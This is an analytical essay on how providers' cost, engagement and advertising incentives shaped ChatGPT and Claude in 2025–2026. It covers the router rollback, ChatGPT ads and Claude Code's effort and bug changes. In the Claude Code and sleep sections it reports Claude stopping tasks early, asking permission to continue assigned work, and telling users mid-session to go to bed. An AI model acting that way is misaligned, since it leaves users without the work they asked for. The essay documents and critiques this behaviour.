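Like Character.AI, OpenAI pays for every answer it gives free users. In December 2025 it stopped automatically sending their harder questions to its slower, more expensive models. Two months later it began showing those users ads.

### The router

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it gave ChatGPT a router, a system that picks which model answers each question. The router sent simple questions to a fast, cheap model and harder ones to a reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering and can take several minutes. OpenAI meant the router to replace a cluttered menu of models, because few users knew which model suited which question.

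ChatGPT's router worked unevenly at first. Fortune (2025) reported that some users suspected OpenAI of deliberately misleading them. OpenAI said it had fixed the routing errors and raised usage limits. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Fortune he believed the router sometimes sent parts of a single query to different models, though he couldn't confirm it.

The router gave many more people answers from reasoning models. Shortly after the launch, Altman said use of these models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

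Reasoning is expensive because the model writes many extra tokens before it answers. Suppose a reasoned answer costs ten times as much as a quick one, and the share of free users' questions that get one rises from 1% to 7%. If a quick answer costs 1 unit, the average cost per answer goes from

$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 10 = 1.09 \qquad\text{to}\qquad 0.93 \times 1 + 0.07 \times 10 = 1.63$$

which is an increase of 50%. The factor of ten is invented, and Altman's percentages may count users rather than questions, in which case the real increase was probably smaller. But with hundreds of millions of free users, even a much smaller increase would be a large sum.

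### Why free users lost it

In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they selected a reasoning model. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router.

OpenAI told WIRED that, according to user feedback, people on the free and Go plans preferred the standard chat experience. A source familiar with the matter told WIRED that the router had reduced the number of daily active users because people didn't want to wait minutes for an answer. OpenAI had reason to take such a loss seriously, because two months earlier the head of ChatGPT had circulated a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

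These explanations are compatible, since people who dislike waiting may both say so in feedback and stop opening the app. But the account of the lost users comes from a single anonymous source, and OpenAI has not published the numbers.

Whichever explanation mattered more, cost and engagement both favored the quick model. Its answers were cheaper to produce, and they apparently brought more people back the next day. The same thing happened when Chai switched to a mixture of small models, so the two pressures do not always conflict. Choosing a default because it raises daily use is engagement optimization, but the same default also causes premature disengagement if it gives someone with a hard question a thin or wrong answer.

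The change helped users with simple questions, such as how long to boil an egg, but those trying to understand something like a tax rule may have lost a better answer without realizing it, because users notice a wait but not the error it would have prevented. The drop in daily users is therefore good evidence that people disliked waiting, but weak evidence that they would have chosen the quick answer if they had seen both.

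Manual selection probably didn't make up for much of the loss. Before the router, fewer than 1% of free users' choices led to a reasoning model, and most of the people who made up the later 7% are unlikely to have started selecting one themselves. The Decoder argues that OpenAI should have taught users that slower answers are often better. It also criticises the "Answer now" button, which stops the model's thinking and produces an immediate reply, saying it makes sense only for engagement metrics. That seems too harsh, because the button leaves the decision to users, who have a good reason to press it when the model takes a long time over a simple question. It also saves OpenAI computing power.

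Paying subscribers kept the router, but that doesn't settle OpenAI's motive. The company may have been trying to save money on people who pay little or nothing. Or subscribers may ask harder questions and mind waiting less, and they had used reasoning models far more even before the router arrived.

The change also removed a safety measure, in which the router passed conversations with signs of psychological distress to a model designed to handle them. OpenAI said this was no longer necessary because GPT-5.2 Instant scored better on safety benchmarks. To fully replace the measure, GPT-5.2 Instant would have to handle these conversations as well as the models that used to take them over, not just better than earlier quick models.

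### What free users get now

OpenAI has since replaced the free default model several times. GPT-5.5 Instant became the default in May 2026, and in August OpenAI moved Free and Go accounts to GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will no longer limit how many texts free accounts can send*. GPT-6 Luna replaced it from 8 October, while paying users got the larger GPT-6 Sol, according to News Wire's *OpenAI brings GPT-6 to free ChatGPT users in New Zealand* (2026).

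A small model can be more accurate than the one it replaces. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an internal test on financial, medical and legal questions. Luna, the new free model, gave about 62% fewer answers with a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model it replaced. Sol, the model subscribers used, gave 68% fewer. For every 100 such answers from the old model, Luna would give about 38 and Sol 32. Free users therefore got a much more accurate model than before, though on these figures it still made errors about a fifth more often than Sol.

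With Luna, OpenAI also removed the limit on text messages for Free and Go users, apart from safeguards against abuse. Limits remain on file uploads, images and other tools. A new Think button lets free users ask for more reasoning on a hard question. The button restores some of what the router did, but only for people who recognise that their question is hard. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), Go subscribers lost the voice model GPT-Live-1 in September and got up to three hours a day with a smaller version instead.

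The August update also made answers shorter for subscribers. In OpenAI's example, a person asks whether they can cycle to the beach after work without getting soaked. GPT-5.5 Instant's answer lists the rain, wind and temperature and includes a warning about coastal mist. GPT-5.6 Sol's answer is that the ride should be dry but with a headwind, followed by an offer to watch the forecast and send an alert if rain appears. This second answer is easier to use and probably costs less to generate. Its closing offer invites another message, but the offer is useful because the weather could change before the ride. Counting how often a chatbot ends with a question would not distinguish this offer from one made only to prolong the conversation.

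### Who sees ads, and what OpenAI has promised

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the first ads on 9 February, for logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans in the United States. OpenAI then extended them to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by 11 August to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. It added 31 European countries later that month, according to *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). EconoTimes reported that the programme covered 89 countries by 22 October. There are no ads on Plus, Pro or business accounts. Logged-out users can now see ads too, according to OpenAI's October help page *Ads in ChatGPT*.

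OpenAI published five principles for advertising before the launch. Under the first four, advertising should support wider access to AI, not influence ChatGPT's answers, keep conversations private from advertisers, and give users control over personalization and a way to avoid ads. Under the fifth, "long-term value", OpenAI promises not to optimize for time spent and says that trust and user experience come before revenue. It repeats the promise about time spent on the October help page.

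The promise about time does not mention return visits, which OpenAI tracks, or the number of messages. It also matters less when advertisers pay for clicks or purchases. AdExchanger reported that OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, made a similar point in June when she said the company wanted its ads judged by whether they help people get things done. Ads of that kind reward OpenAI for conversations about things to buy. This incentive differs from the one to prolong conversations, and the promise doesn't address it.

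Some of ChatGPT's advertising space has also gone unsold. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports that OpenAI made agreements with two advertising-technology companies to sell it. As long as some space is left over, an extra message may only add to the unsold space.

However, OpenAI's own settings do connect ads with use. A free user who turns ads off gets fewer messages a day and loses some tools, such as image generation. When such a user reaches a limit, ChatGPT may display a banner offering more use if they pay for a subscription or turn the ads back on. Chai's limits also appear when a person most wants to continue, but Chai's users get past them by paying.

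In March OpenAI reported that ads had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed them. This is some evidence that the ads haven't driven people away, but OpenAI did not publish the measures, and people often ignore an ad without dismissing it. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that the principles will last, because technology companies have a record of putting advertising revenue ahead of ethics. That record is a good reason to check whether OpenAI keeps its promises, but it is not evidence that OpenAI has broken one. Outsiders can do some of this checking. In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, for example, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discuss a large-scale analysis of who sees the ads.

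The principles may also not fully cover newer kinds of ads. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, which the company began testing in September. Clicking on an ad opens a conversation with a chatbot sponsored by the business. OpenAI's promise of independence concerns ChatGPT's own answers, and a business that sponsors an agent has an obvious reason to keep a hesitant customer talking.

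### Selling the wait

In *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), published on 5 October, OpenAI introduced a visual ad that appears while ChatGPT is making an image. The user sees several pictures from one advertiser, with a label and a link, which disappear when the image is ready. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI planned to start testing the format in the United States that month, "initially during image generation". Schwartz's *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reported that it appeared to be live by 10 November. Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) describes it more broadly as advertising in the processing time between prompts, but so far OpenAI has announced it only for image generation.

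Until then, a wait had been bad for OpenAI as well as for the user. People leave when answers are slow, as WIRED's source said about the router and as Chai found when an extra second per reply shortened conversations by 3%. If OpenAI can sell the wait, part of that loss comes back as revenue. For each additional second that an image takes, the provider's gain is

$$\text{gain} = s + a - l$$

where $s$ is the computing cost it saves by working more slowly, $a$ is the extra advertising revenue, and $l$ is what it loses because users get impatient. Suppose a second saves 0.01 cents and loses 0.03. Without ads, slowing down costs the company 0.02 cents, so it has a reason to stay fast. If the ad earns another 0.025 cents in that second, the company gains 0.005 cents by being slower.

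The effect is probably weaker than this. An ad that pays by the click earns more from an extra second only if that second makes a click more likely, and a person who has looked at the pictures for ten seconds is unlikely to click because of an eleventh. But people need a few seconds to notice the ad, so a model that finished an image in one second would leave almost no advertising time to sell. The incentive is therefore more to avoid making images too fast for people to notice an ad than to make people wait ever longer.

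Showing ads while the model reasons could also benefit users. OpenAI withdrew the router when slow answers were raising its expenses and reducing its number of daily users. If ads paid for the reasoning, OpenAI could afford to give free users more of it, and a person with a hard question might prefer a good answer with an ad to a poor one without. The danger is that OpenAI would also have an incentive to make the model reason for a long time about easy questions.

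There is no evidence that OpenAI has slowed anything down. In September, a month before it announced the ads, it said its new image model was faster. It also gave some users a game of Snake to play while they waited. The ad system runs separately, so a slow ad doesn't delay an answer, but a company could still slow answers by choosing a slower model or using fewer processors.

Comparing waiting times would help to detect such a choice, but it is hard to find a suitable comparison group. Subscribers see no ads, but they may get faster service because they pay. Free users who turn off ads can't serve as a comparison because they lose image generation. A better test would compare free users in the United States with those in countries without the new format, using the same image model, and check whether their waiting times diverged after the ads began.

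### Advertising or subscriptions

A company that shows ads to free users may earn money now but lose people who would later have subscribed. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model this choice for AI systems that answer questions directly instead of listing links. For each question from a free user, the provider decides whether to include an ad. The user then either reads the answer or goes elsewhere, with probability

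$$\Pr(\text{read}) = \frac{e^{v_a}}{e^{v_a} + e^{v_0}}$$

where $v_a$ is the value of the answer to the user and $v_0$ is the value of the best alternative, such as a rival chatbot. If $v_0 = 0$ and an ad lowers $v_a$ from 1.5 to 1.2, the chance that the user reads the answer falls from 82% to 77%.

Answers with and without ads take the same amount of computing. An answer with an ad earns the provider revenue $R$ if the user reads it. An answer without one earns nothing immediately, but it adds to the user's good experience, which makes the user more likely to stay and eventually subscribe. Ads make the user more likely to leave for good, though they can also make a subscription more attractive, since people pay to avoid them.

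The provider should therefore show an ad only if

$$R \times \Pr(\text{read} \mid \text{ad}) \;\ge\; \beta\,(F_{\text{no ad}} - F_{\text{ad}})$$

Here $F$ is the profit the provider expects from this user in future, and $\beta$, a number below 1, reduces it because later money is worth less. Suppose the right-hand side is 1 cent. If there is a 77% chance that the user reads the answer, an ad has to bring in at least 1.3 cents to be worth showing. An ad might bring in that much on a question about hotels but not on one about the causes of the First World War.

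This cutoff is the paper's main result. It favours ads when a question is valuable to advertisers, and answers without ads when users are sensitive to advertising or when the provider cares more about the future. Subscriptions matter most for users who are close to buying one. The model values a subscriber at

$$\frac{p - \kappa_{\text{sub}}}{1-\beta}$$

where $p$ is the price and $\kappa_{\text{sub}}$ the computing cost per period. Someone who pays 20 dollars a month and costs 8 is worth 240 dollars if $\beta$ is 0.95, far more than any single ad could earn. If free use is expensive, the provider has another reason to leave out the ad and win the subscription. If subscribers are expensive, it has less reason to do so. For heavy users who cost more than their fee, the value is negative, so the provider would rather not convert them at all.

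Zhang and colleagues also simulated 500 users over 20 periods. Showing ads on every answer earned more at first, but it drove users away and produced fewer subscriptions. Never showing ads retained the most users and produced the most subscribers, but it had the greatest short-term cost. The best policy decided whether to show ads based on each user's history. Switching to ad-free answers later did not recover what the provider had lost by starting with too many ads. The pattern held when the researchers changed users' sensitivity to ads, advertising revenue, computing cost and competition.

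However, the simulation shows what follows from its assumptions, not how ChatGPT's users behave. In the model, only ad-free answers improve a user's experience, although most people would presumably still find a good answer helpful with an ad beneath it. If ads affect trust as little as OpenAI reports, the cutoff moves towards showing more of them. The model also has no plan like Go, whose subscribers pay and still see ads.

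For conflicts between providers and users, a more important omission is the provider's control over its answers. In the paper's model, every free answer costs the same and each user asks one question per period, so the provider can't save money with a weaker AI model, drop a router or encourage an extra message. A real provider could follow the paper's optimal advertising policy and still give people worse answers than they need.

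Zhang and colleagues conclude that stronger rivals push a provider towards ad-free answers, because users can leave more easily. This proof also depends on an assumption, that the long-term advantage of ad-free answers grows as rivals improve. That is plausible, but the advantage could also shrink. If users are likely to leave soon whatever the provider does, it has less to gain from building their loyalty and more reason to show an ad while they are still there.

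Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials contrasting its ad-free chatbot with ChatGPT to give users a reason to switch, according to The Next Web (2026). OpenAI still expanded ads from one country to 89 in about eight months. This suggests that either free users don't mind the ads enough to leave, or the ad revenue makes up for losing the users who do leave.

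## Claude Code: three changes that reduced the model's work in spring 2026

Anthropic shows no ads in Claude, so a subscriber who stays longer brings in no extra revenue that day, while everything Claude does adds to Anthropic's computing costs. In spring 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had started doing less. When given a task, Claude Code reads a project's files, edits them, runs tests and reports back, often after dozens of steps.

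Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traced the complaints to three changes. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort, introduced a bug that erased earlier reasoning, and told the model to write less. The changes reached different users at different times, so they looked like a general but erratic decline. They did not affect customers who connected their own software directly to the models.

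### A lower default for effort

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6, then its flagship model, in February, it set the default effort in Claude Code to high. On 4 March it lowered the default to medium. The company says that at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen, and that the model used a disproportionate number of tokens. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but was much faster on most tasks. It also let users work longer before reaching their usage limits. A message inside the program explained the change.

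Hallie (2026) explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* that the effort level affects how long Claude thinks, how many files it reads, how much it checks, and how far it gets through a task before returning to the user. At low effort, Claude tends to ask for more context instead of using tokens to find it. In Hallie's illustration, Claude produces about seven times as many tokens for the same request at the higher of two effort levels.

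Suppose a programmer asks Claude to rename a function throughout a project. Claude might search every file, change 14 places and run the tests, or, with less effort, change only the nine places it has already seen and report that it is done. Stopping at nine is premature disengagement, even though the conversation continues and the report is friendly. It is hard to notice because the programmer sees the report but not the files Claude never opened.

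Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices at startup, made the effort selector more visible, and brought back "ultrathink", a keyword for requesting deeper thinking. Most users still kept the default of medium effort. On 7 April the company restored the higher default, after users said they would rather start at the higher setting and choose less effort for simple tasks.

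Most people may have kept medium because it was good enough for them. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, ran one model three times at each of three effort levels on two small tests, and every run got full marks. High effort only took longer, by about half on the coding test. Saxton points out that such small tasks show nothing about long, hard work.

But people also keep defaults because they don't think about them, so whoever sets the default decides for most users. Few free ChatGPT users chose a reasoning model before OpenAI's router began choosing for them. Some users can't change the default. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that subscribers to Anthropic's cheaper Pro plan couldn't change the effort level in the desktop app or in Cowork, a related product. The number of users who kept medium effort is therefore weak evidence that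 they preferred it.

It is not entirely clear when everyone got the higher default back. Anthropic gives the date as 7 April, but a week later Nolan reported that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, had said the company would test high effort for Team and Enterprise customers. Cherny may have said this before 7 April, or the first reversal may have left out some plans.

### A bug that erased earlier reasoning

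Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the model can use its reasons for an earlier edit on later turns. On 26 March, Anthropic began removing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour, by which time their cache had expired, to make them quicker and cheaper to resume.

The program should have discarded Claude's earlier reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the program discarded even the reasoning from the current turn. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and it seemed forgetful and repetitive to users.

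The bug probably cost Anthropic money. Each removal changed the stored conversation, so the cached copy no longer matched and the server had to process text it could otherwise have reused. At the prices given earlier, storing text again can cost 20 times as much as reading it from the cache. Anthropic believes this extra processing explains why some users' limits ran out unusually fast. A company trying to save computing would not have chosen the bug, although the intended version would have saved some.

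Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of tests, and it caused trouble only in sessions that had been idle. Two unrelated experiments also made the problem harder to reproduce inside the company. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. When engineers later gave the company's automated reviewer the faulty code and the related code needed for context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

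### Shorter messages and a 3% drop

Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tended to write a lot, so Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to limit text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task required more. A tool call is a single action, such as reading a file or running a test.

Anthropic had tested the instruction internally for several weeks without seeing any loss of quality. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the prompt one at a time and used a wider set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

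Anthropic doesn't explain why shorter messages made the code worse. One plausible reason is that the model rereads its own messages before each later step. A remark such as "the settings file overrides this value" informs the user, but it can also keep the model from making a mistake later. A limit meant to give the user less to read could therefore also remove information the model would have used.

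A loss of this size is easy to miss. Suppose a test has 500 tasks and the model normally solves 80% of them. If chance affects each task independently, the difference between two runs has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points even when nothing has changed, so a real drop of three points would be hard to distinguish from chance in a single comparison.

Some users doubted that the instruction had been removed. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, one reported finding similar instructions to be brief in the prompt after Anthropic withdrew it. That user wrote a script to counteract them and said the results improved. InfoQ takes this as confirming Anthropic's diagnosis, but the script targeted five different failings, so the improvement doesn't show which of them mattered.

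### What one user's logs showed

The most detailed outside evidence came from a heavy user's records. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyzes 6,852 session files from four projects, with 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April. News reports credited the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, whose GitHub post made it widely known. benvanik writes in the introduction that Claude produced the analysis from his data.

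| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These figures show less reading before each edit and more corrections afterwards, which is what lower effort should produce. They don't measure whether the finished code was correct.

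benvanik also wrote a script that stopped Claude from ending its turn when its message contained phrases such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue?". He reports that it stepped in 173 times in 17 days from 8 March, and never before then. In 40 cases Claude was asking permission to go on with work it had already been given. A question like that ends the work early but makes the conversation longer, since the user has to write back to get the rest. A company that monitored only the number of messages could mistake this for greater engagement.

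The comparison with earlier weeks is less reliable than it looks. benvanik added each phrase after a particular incident, so the script may have found nothing before 8 March because it did not yet exist. The counts are also inconsistent, since the five categories add up to 149 and the daily figures to 176. Some of the forbidden phrases could have been correct. The script treated "existing bug" as an attempt to avoid responsibility even if the bug had been there before.

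The dates also only partly fit Anthropic's account. Most of the fall in reading happened in February, before any of the three changes. The median block of reasoning also shrank that month, from about 2,200 characters to about 720. Cherny replied that the analysis had probably misread some of the data, because Anthropic had begun hiding the model's reasoning without reducing it. But the logs still contained all the reasoning in February, so hiding it can't explain that month's decline. A more likely cause is "adaptive thinking", which arrived with Opus 4.6 in early February and lets the model decide how much to reason. Anthropic's account does not list it among the mistakes.

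The user's workload had also changed. In February benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time. In March he ran five to ten or more, across ten projects, and his requests to the model rose from 1,498 to 119,341. The percentages in the table imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and 15,000 in the last. Some of the later work went through helper agents, so one agent may have edited a file that another had read. The logs are good evidence that Claude behaved differently for this user, but they don't show whether the product, his workload or both caused the difference. They also end before the instruction to write less was added, and they cover only the first week of the bug.

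Other outside evidence was mixed. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). The security company Veracode found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of its test tasks, about the same as the much older Opus 4.1, at 51%. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* suggests that some of the complaints may also reflect people noticing more flaws once a tool no longer amazes them.

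### Saving computing or saving users' limits

Many users suspected that Anthropic had reduced Claude's work because it was short of computing power. Anthropic did have a shortage. In February, the research firm SemiAnalysis had described computing power as the main limit on the company's growth, according to Slashdot's *Claude Code is the Inflection Point*. Anthropic's annualized revenue then rose to $30 billion, from $9 billion at the end of 2025. The service had outages, and the company tightened limits at busy hours. It told Fortune that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure.

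Axios reported that Anthropic denied the lower default had anything to do with this. In its April account, Anthropic said it never degrades its models on purpose. It gave delay, token use and users' limits as its reasons for the lower default. Under a flat subscription, a company would act in much the same way for those reasons as for the suspected one.

Suppose a subscription allows 1,000 units of computing a week, and a task takes 10 units at high effort and 6 at medium.

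| Subscriber | At high effort | At medium effort | Saved by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants 30 tasks a week | 30 tasks, 300 units | 30 tasks, 180 units | 120 units |
| Wants 160 tasks a week | 100 tasks, 1,000 units | 160 tasks, 960 units | 40 units |

The heavy user gets 60 more tasks, and the company saves little computing. For that user, Anthropic's explanation is true, provided the less thorough work is good enough. The light user would not have reached the limit anyway and gains only speed, while the company saves 40% of the computing. Anthropic has not published how many subscribers reach their limits, so outsiders can't tell which case was more common.

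The same ambiguity applies to idle sessions, because processing fewer tokens would have helped both the company and its users. Cherny gave the example of someone who leaves a 900,000-token conversation for an hour and then uses up a large part of their allowance with the next message. A commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the company wanted to cut its own costs and that "latency" was "a convenient excuse".

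benvanik's bill shows how much could be at stake. He paid $400 for March and used computing that he valued at $42,121 at retail prices. He argued that reduced thinking was a false economy for Anthropic too, because a model that gets things wrong needs many more requests to finish the job. That is plausible for hard tasks, but his estimate of the waste depends on a guess about how much of March's increase came from running more sessions.

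His logs also allow a rough test of the shortage theory. If Anthropic had rationed thinking when its processors were busiest, Claude should have thought less during American working hours. After 8 March, it thought more during those hours, an estimated 589 characters per block compared with 485 in the evening and at night. benvanik still concluded that thinking depended on load, because it varied so much from hour to hour, but part of that variation comes from a single hour with only 13 blocks of reasoning.

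Anthropic's next steps count somewhat against the suspicion. It restored the higher default on 7 April and, nine days later, raised it further for Opus 4.7. Both steps use more computing, and the company was still waiting for new capacity from Amazon and Google. Its large supply deal with SpaceX became news only in May, and led Orosz (2026) to ask, in *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?*, whether a shortage had been behind the company's behaviour. However, angry customers were cancelling subscriptions by the time it raised the default, which would have been a good reason to spend more whatever the original motive was.

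On this evidence, Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort level, which saved computing power, but nobody has shown that this saving was the reason. The company's internal records could settle the question, particularly if the staff who proposed medium effort had estimated how many processors it would free.

### Defaults and disclosure since April

LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) criticises the company for degrading the tool "silently" for seven weeks. This is unfair about the effort change, which Anthropic announced in the program and in its changelog, though many users missed the announcement. The criticism better fits the period of complaints, when Anthropic's first statements suggested that nothing was wrong. Nolan reported that users complained of feeling "gaslit".

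Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits on 23 April. It also promised to have more of its staff use the public version of Claude Code, to test each change to the system prompt more widely, and to introduce changes gradually if they might make the model less capable. These measures address the failures it found, but none would let a user see how much work Claude had put into a particular answer.

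The default for Opus 4.7 became "xhigh", a new level above high. Users who had never chosen a level moved to it automatically, according to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*. By leaving the setting alone, they now got more work from Claude per request and used up their limits faster. The effort menu in Claude's apps now marks the default for each model, and Anthropic warns there that higher levels reach the limits sooner. In July Hallie described the default as the level at which Claude spends what most people would want to spend on a task. By September Anthropic was also warning developers, in a post that Saxton quotes, that too little effort makes the model stop before it has enough evidence, while too much keeps it deliberating after the evidence has run out.

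Anthropic has since rationed usage more openly. On 29 August it announced that weekly limits in Claude Code would rise permanently by 25% from mid-September. In the same thread, it said this was a 17% cut from the current level, because a temporary increase of 50% was ending. *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026) explains that both figures are correct, because a user whose old limit was 100 went from 150 to 125. People disliked the cut, but they could see it and plan around it, whereas a lower effort setting leaves the allowance unchanged and reduces how much each request accomplishes.

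The problem of idle sessions has come back in a different form. On 30 October Anthropic (2026) listed a new feature in the Claude Code changelog. When someone leaves a conversation of more than 200,000 tokens idle, the program prepares a summary, and if the cache has expired, it uses the summary for the next message. A few days later, Anthropic warned in another entry that the model's earlier thinking "can now be dropped" when users resume some older conversations. Users can find all this in the changelog, but the entries are listed among dozens of others.

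Claude can also stop too soon without any change to its settings. Users have reported that it tells them to rest or go to bed, which is easy to notice. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, the guide to a model released in November, advises developers on what to do when "a turn ends before the work is done".

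## Claude telling users to go to sleep

In the same spring that programmers complained about Claude Code's lower effort, other users noticed Claude ending its replies with advice to get some rest. *Claude is telling users to go to sleep mid-session* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) found hundreds of such reports on Reddit, going back months. Claude told one person to go to sleep three times in one night. Another wrote that Claude often did this at around 8:30 in the morning, suggesting they rest and continue the work "in the morning". Some users found the messages thoughtful, and others found them annoying.

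PCWorld's *Claude keeps nagging users to go to sleep* (2026) reports that the behavior began by March at the latest and affected models from Sonnet 4.6 to Opus 4.7. In one case, Claude tried to end a late-night coding session, saying the user's work would be better after some sleep. That counts as premature disengagement if the user wanted to finish, even though they could still send another message. The usual harm was probably brief irritation, but it would be greater if Claude also put off the work or if a user with a deadline followed the advice.

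Nobody has published a measurement of how often Claude tells users to go to sleep. Hundreds of posts could appear whether it happens in one long conversation in ten or one in ten thousand, and PCWorld's writer had never received such a message. The posts are also a poor guide to when it happens, because people are probably more likely to post about being told to go to bed at breakfast time than at 1 a.m.

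Sam McAllister, who works at Anthropic, wrote on X that the behaviour was a "bit of a character tic" and that the company hoped to fix it in future models. Noqta's *Anthropic Explains Why Claude Keeps Telling Users to Go to Sleep* (2026) quotes him as adding that Claude was often wrong about the time and could be "too coddling". Despite the article's title, none of the remarks it quotes gives a cause. Its explanation, that a wellbeing instruction misfires, comes from unnamed outside analysts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its next model, Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, does not mention the habit in its summary of test results, so it is unclear whether Anthropic had fixed it by then.

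### Four explanations and their predictions

Many users suspected that Claude told them to go to sleep because Anthropic wanted to save computing power. Glitchwire describes a theory that circulated on X and Reddit, in which the messages shorten sessions while looking like concern for the user. Anthropic could have done this by adding a hidden instruction at busy times or by training the model to wrap conversations up.

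The second explanation is that Anthropic trained Claude to look after users and Claude applies that training too broadly. Anthropic says it rewards Claude during training for appropriate answers in sensitive conversations. It judges these answers partly by people's preferences and partly by its own idea of Claude's character. A person rating a single reply may well like a kind closing line. The same line is less welcome the third time in one night, but that rater wouldn't see the repetition.

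Jan Liphardt, a bioengineering professor at Stanford, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Claude may simply be repeating what people write in similar situations, having been trained on thousands of books in which humans need sleep. Companion apps may similarly have learned from romantic fiction to plead with users who are leaving. Leo Derikiants, who runs a small AI laboratory, suggested instead that Claude says good night when its context window, all the text a model can take into account at once, is nearly full.

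| Explanation | Time of day | Length of chat | Type of plan | Programming interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving computing, by hidden instruction | Busy hours | Mostly long, expensive chats | Free and flat-fee plans | Rare, since customers pay per token |
| Saving computing, by training | Any | More in long chats | All | Present |
| Training for wellbeing | Whenever the text suggests that it is late or the user is tired | More in long or emotional chats | All | Present |
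| Copying human writing | The same | More in chats that read like an all-night struggle | All | Present |
| Nearly full context window | Any | Only close to the limit | All, at the same fullness | Present |

The reports are the best test of the context-window explanation, which might account for a few cases at most. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 all have windows of a million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*, enough for 2,000 turns at the 500 tokens per turn assumed earlier. A long programming session can come close to that limit, but the brief afternoon session that Noqta mentions could not. The Opus models also receive no count of the space they have left. The current version of the page says that only two older models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, get one. An earlier version also included Sonnet 4.6, so that model may have had a count, but this would not explain the same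 habit in Opus.

A message telling a user to sleep at 8:30 in the morning shows that Claude was not working from an accurate clock. It does not prove Noqta's claim that Claude had no clock at all. The system prompt for a later model, Fable 5.1, has a field for the current date and time. If earlier prompts had one too and the app filled it in only when a conversation began, a chat started at midnight and resumed at breakfast would still show the midnight time. Otherwise Claude would have to guess the time from the user's messages, and messages about a long struggle with a bug are much the same at any hour.

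If Claude had a hidden instruction to send these messages during busy periods, they should be more common during working hours, when demand is high. Some users reported getting them in the morning and many late at night, when American demand is presumably lower. This is only weak evidence against such an instruction, because users seldom said where they were. They also seldom said which plan they had, so the reports can't show whether paying customers got these messages less often than free users.

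Claude's behaviour through its programming interface could show whether the sleep messages come from a hidden instruction or from training. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's own prompts apply to its apps, not to software that connects directly to the model, so a habit that came only from those prompts would disappear there. DevToolsPicks, in *Claude Keeps Telling You to Go to Sleep*, says that the messages are rare through the interface, but gives no measurements. Developers often use the interface for single jobs such as sorting emails, where advice about sleep would seldom come up anyway. Noqta reports the habit in Claude Code too, which would point towards training because Claude Code has a different prompt from the chat app. Neither claim is well enough supported to show which explanation is right.

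The prompt Anthropic published for Opus 4.7 makes it less likely that Claude was deliberately instructed to cut conversations short. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) quotes a new rule under which Claude, once it has started a task, "sees it through to a complete answer rather than stopping partway". PCWorld lists Opus 4.7 among the affected models, so the habit apparently persisted despite the rule. However, Anthropic doesn't publish every version of its prompts, and another layer of instructions could have contained something different. Noqta describes a wellbeing reminder that the app inserts into long conversations, but gives no source for it. Such a reminder would explain why the messages about sleep cluster in long conversations.

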